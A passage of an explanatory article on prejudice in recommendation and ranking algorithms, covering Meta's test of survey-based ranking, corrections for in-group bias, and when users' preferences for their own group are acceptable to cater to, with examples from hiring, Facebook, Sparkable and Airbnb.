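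The new model identified videos that matched users' interests with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the rule it replaced. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Survey answers can therefore improve a large commercial ranker without reducing engagement. Meta doesn't report whether the change affected creators of different races or genders, so the test doesn't show whether surveys reduce prejudice. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that using surveys to rank content is far from widespread.

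Companies that set out to reduce gaps between groups have mostly kept the labels as they were and changed either the training penalty, as Google did, or the delivery, as Meta did for housing adverts. Nobody seems to have published a live test in which a company estimated β and divided its clicks by it.

### When prejudice is also a preference

In hiring, a candidate's suitability doesn't depend on who is judging, so an employer who passes over a better candidate because of her gender has made a mistake. In settings like this, correcting β treats women fairly and gives employers as a whole better candidates, so the aim of the correction is clear even when the right value of β is uncertain.

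People have no common standard for what makes a flatmate, a partner or a novel suitable. If someone wants to live with a person of the same religion, a ranker that learns this preference is accurate. To correct the ranker, the company would have to decide which of its users' tastes are acceptable, and many people would rather not give the company that power.

Part of the disagreement disappears if users don't endorse their own behaviour. Agan and colleagues found that Facebook users expressed almost no preference for in-group posts when asked what they wanted, so a correction would serve the users as well as the people who write the posts. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) develop this idea more generally in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. They argue that respecting every choice leaves people with their mistakes, while nudging everyone in the same direction ignores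 how much people differ. They want algorithms to help each person work out what they would choose after reflection.

That still leaves prejudices that people hold after reflection. One argument against catering to them is that rankings affect the people who are ranked. One reader who avoids novels by women does little harm, but if a site learns the same habit from a million readers, women may be unable to make a living from writing. A shared model can also spread the habit to readers who never had it. Tastes also depend partly on rankings, since people choose partly from what they have been shown. Some sites deliberately work against this, such as Sparkable, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes as a non-profit social platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who previously disagreed with each other.

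Airbnb is a harder case because hosts sell a service to the public but also choose who will sleep in their home, which is about as personal as choosing a flatmate. The company hides guests' photos until the host accepts, which removes one cue but leaves the host free to refuse.

A ranker could similarly ignore the group and leave the choice to the user. A reader who prefers novels by men can still pick them from a neutral list with a little extra scrolling, and the preference then affects the result only once, without the double penalty. But if someone will only live with people of their own religion, a neutral list leads to more fruitless messages and more rejections for the people who receive them.
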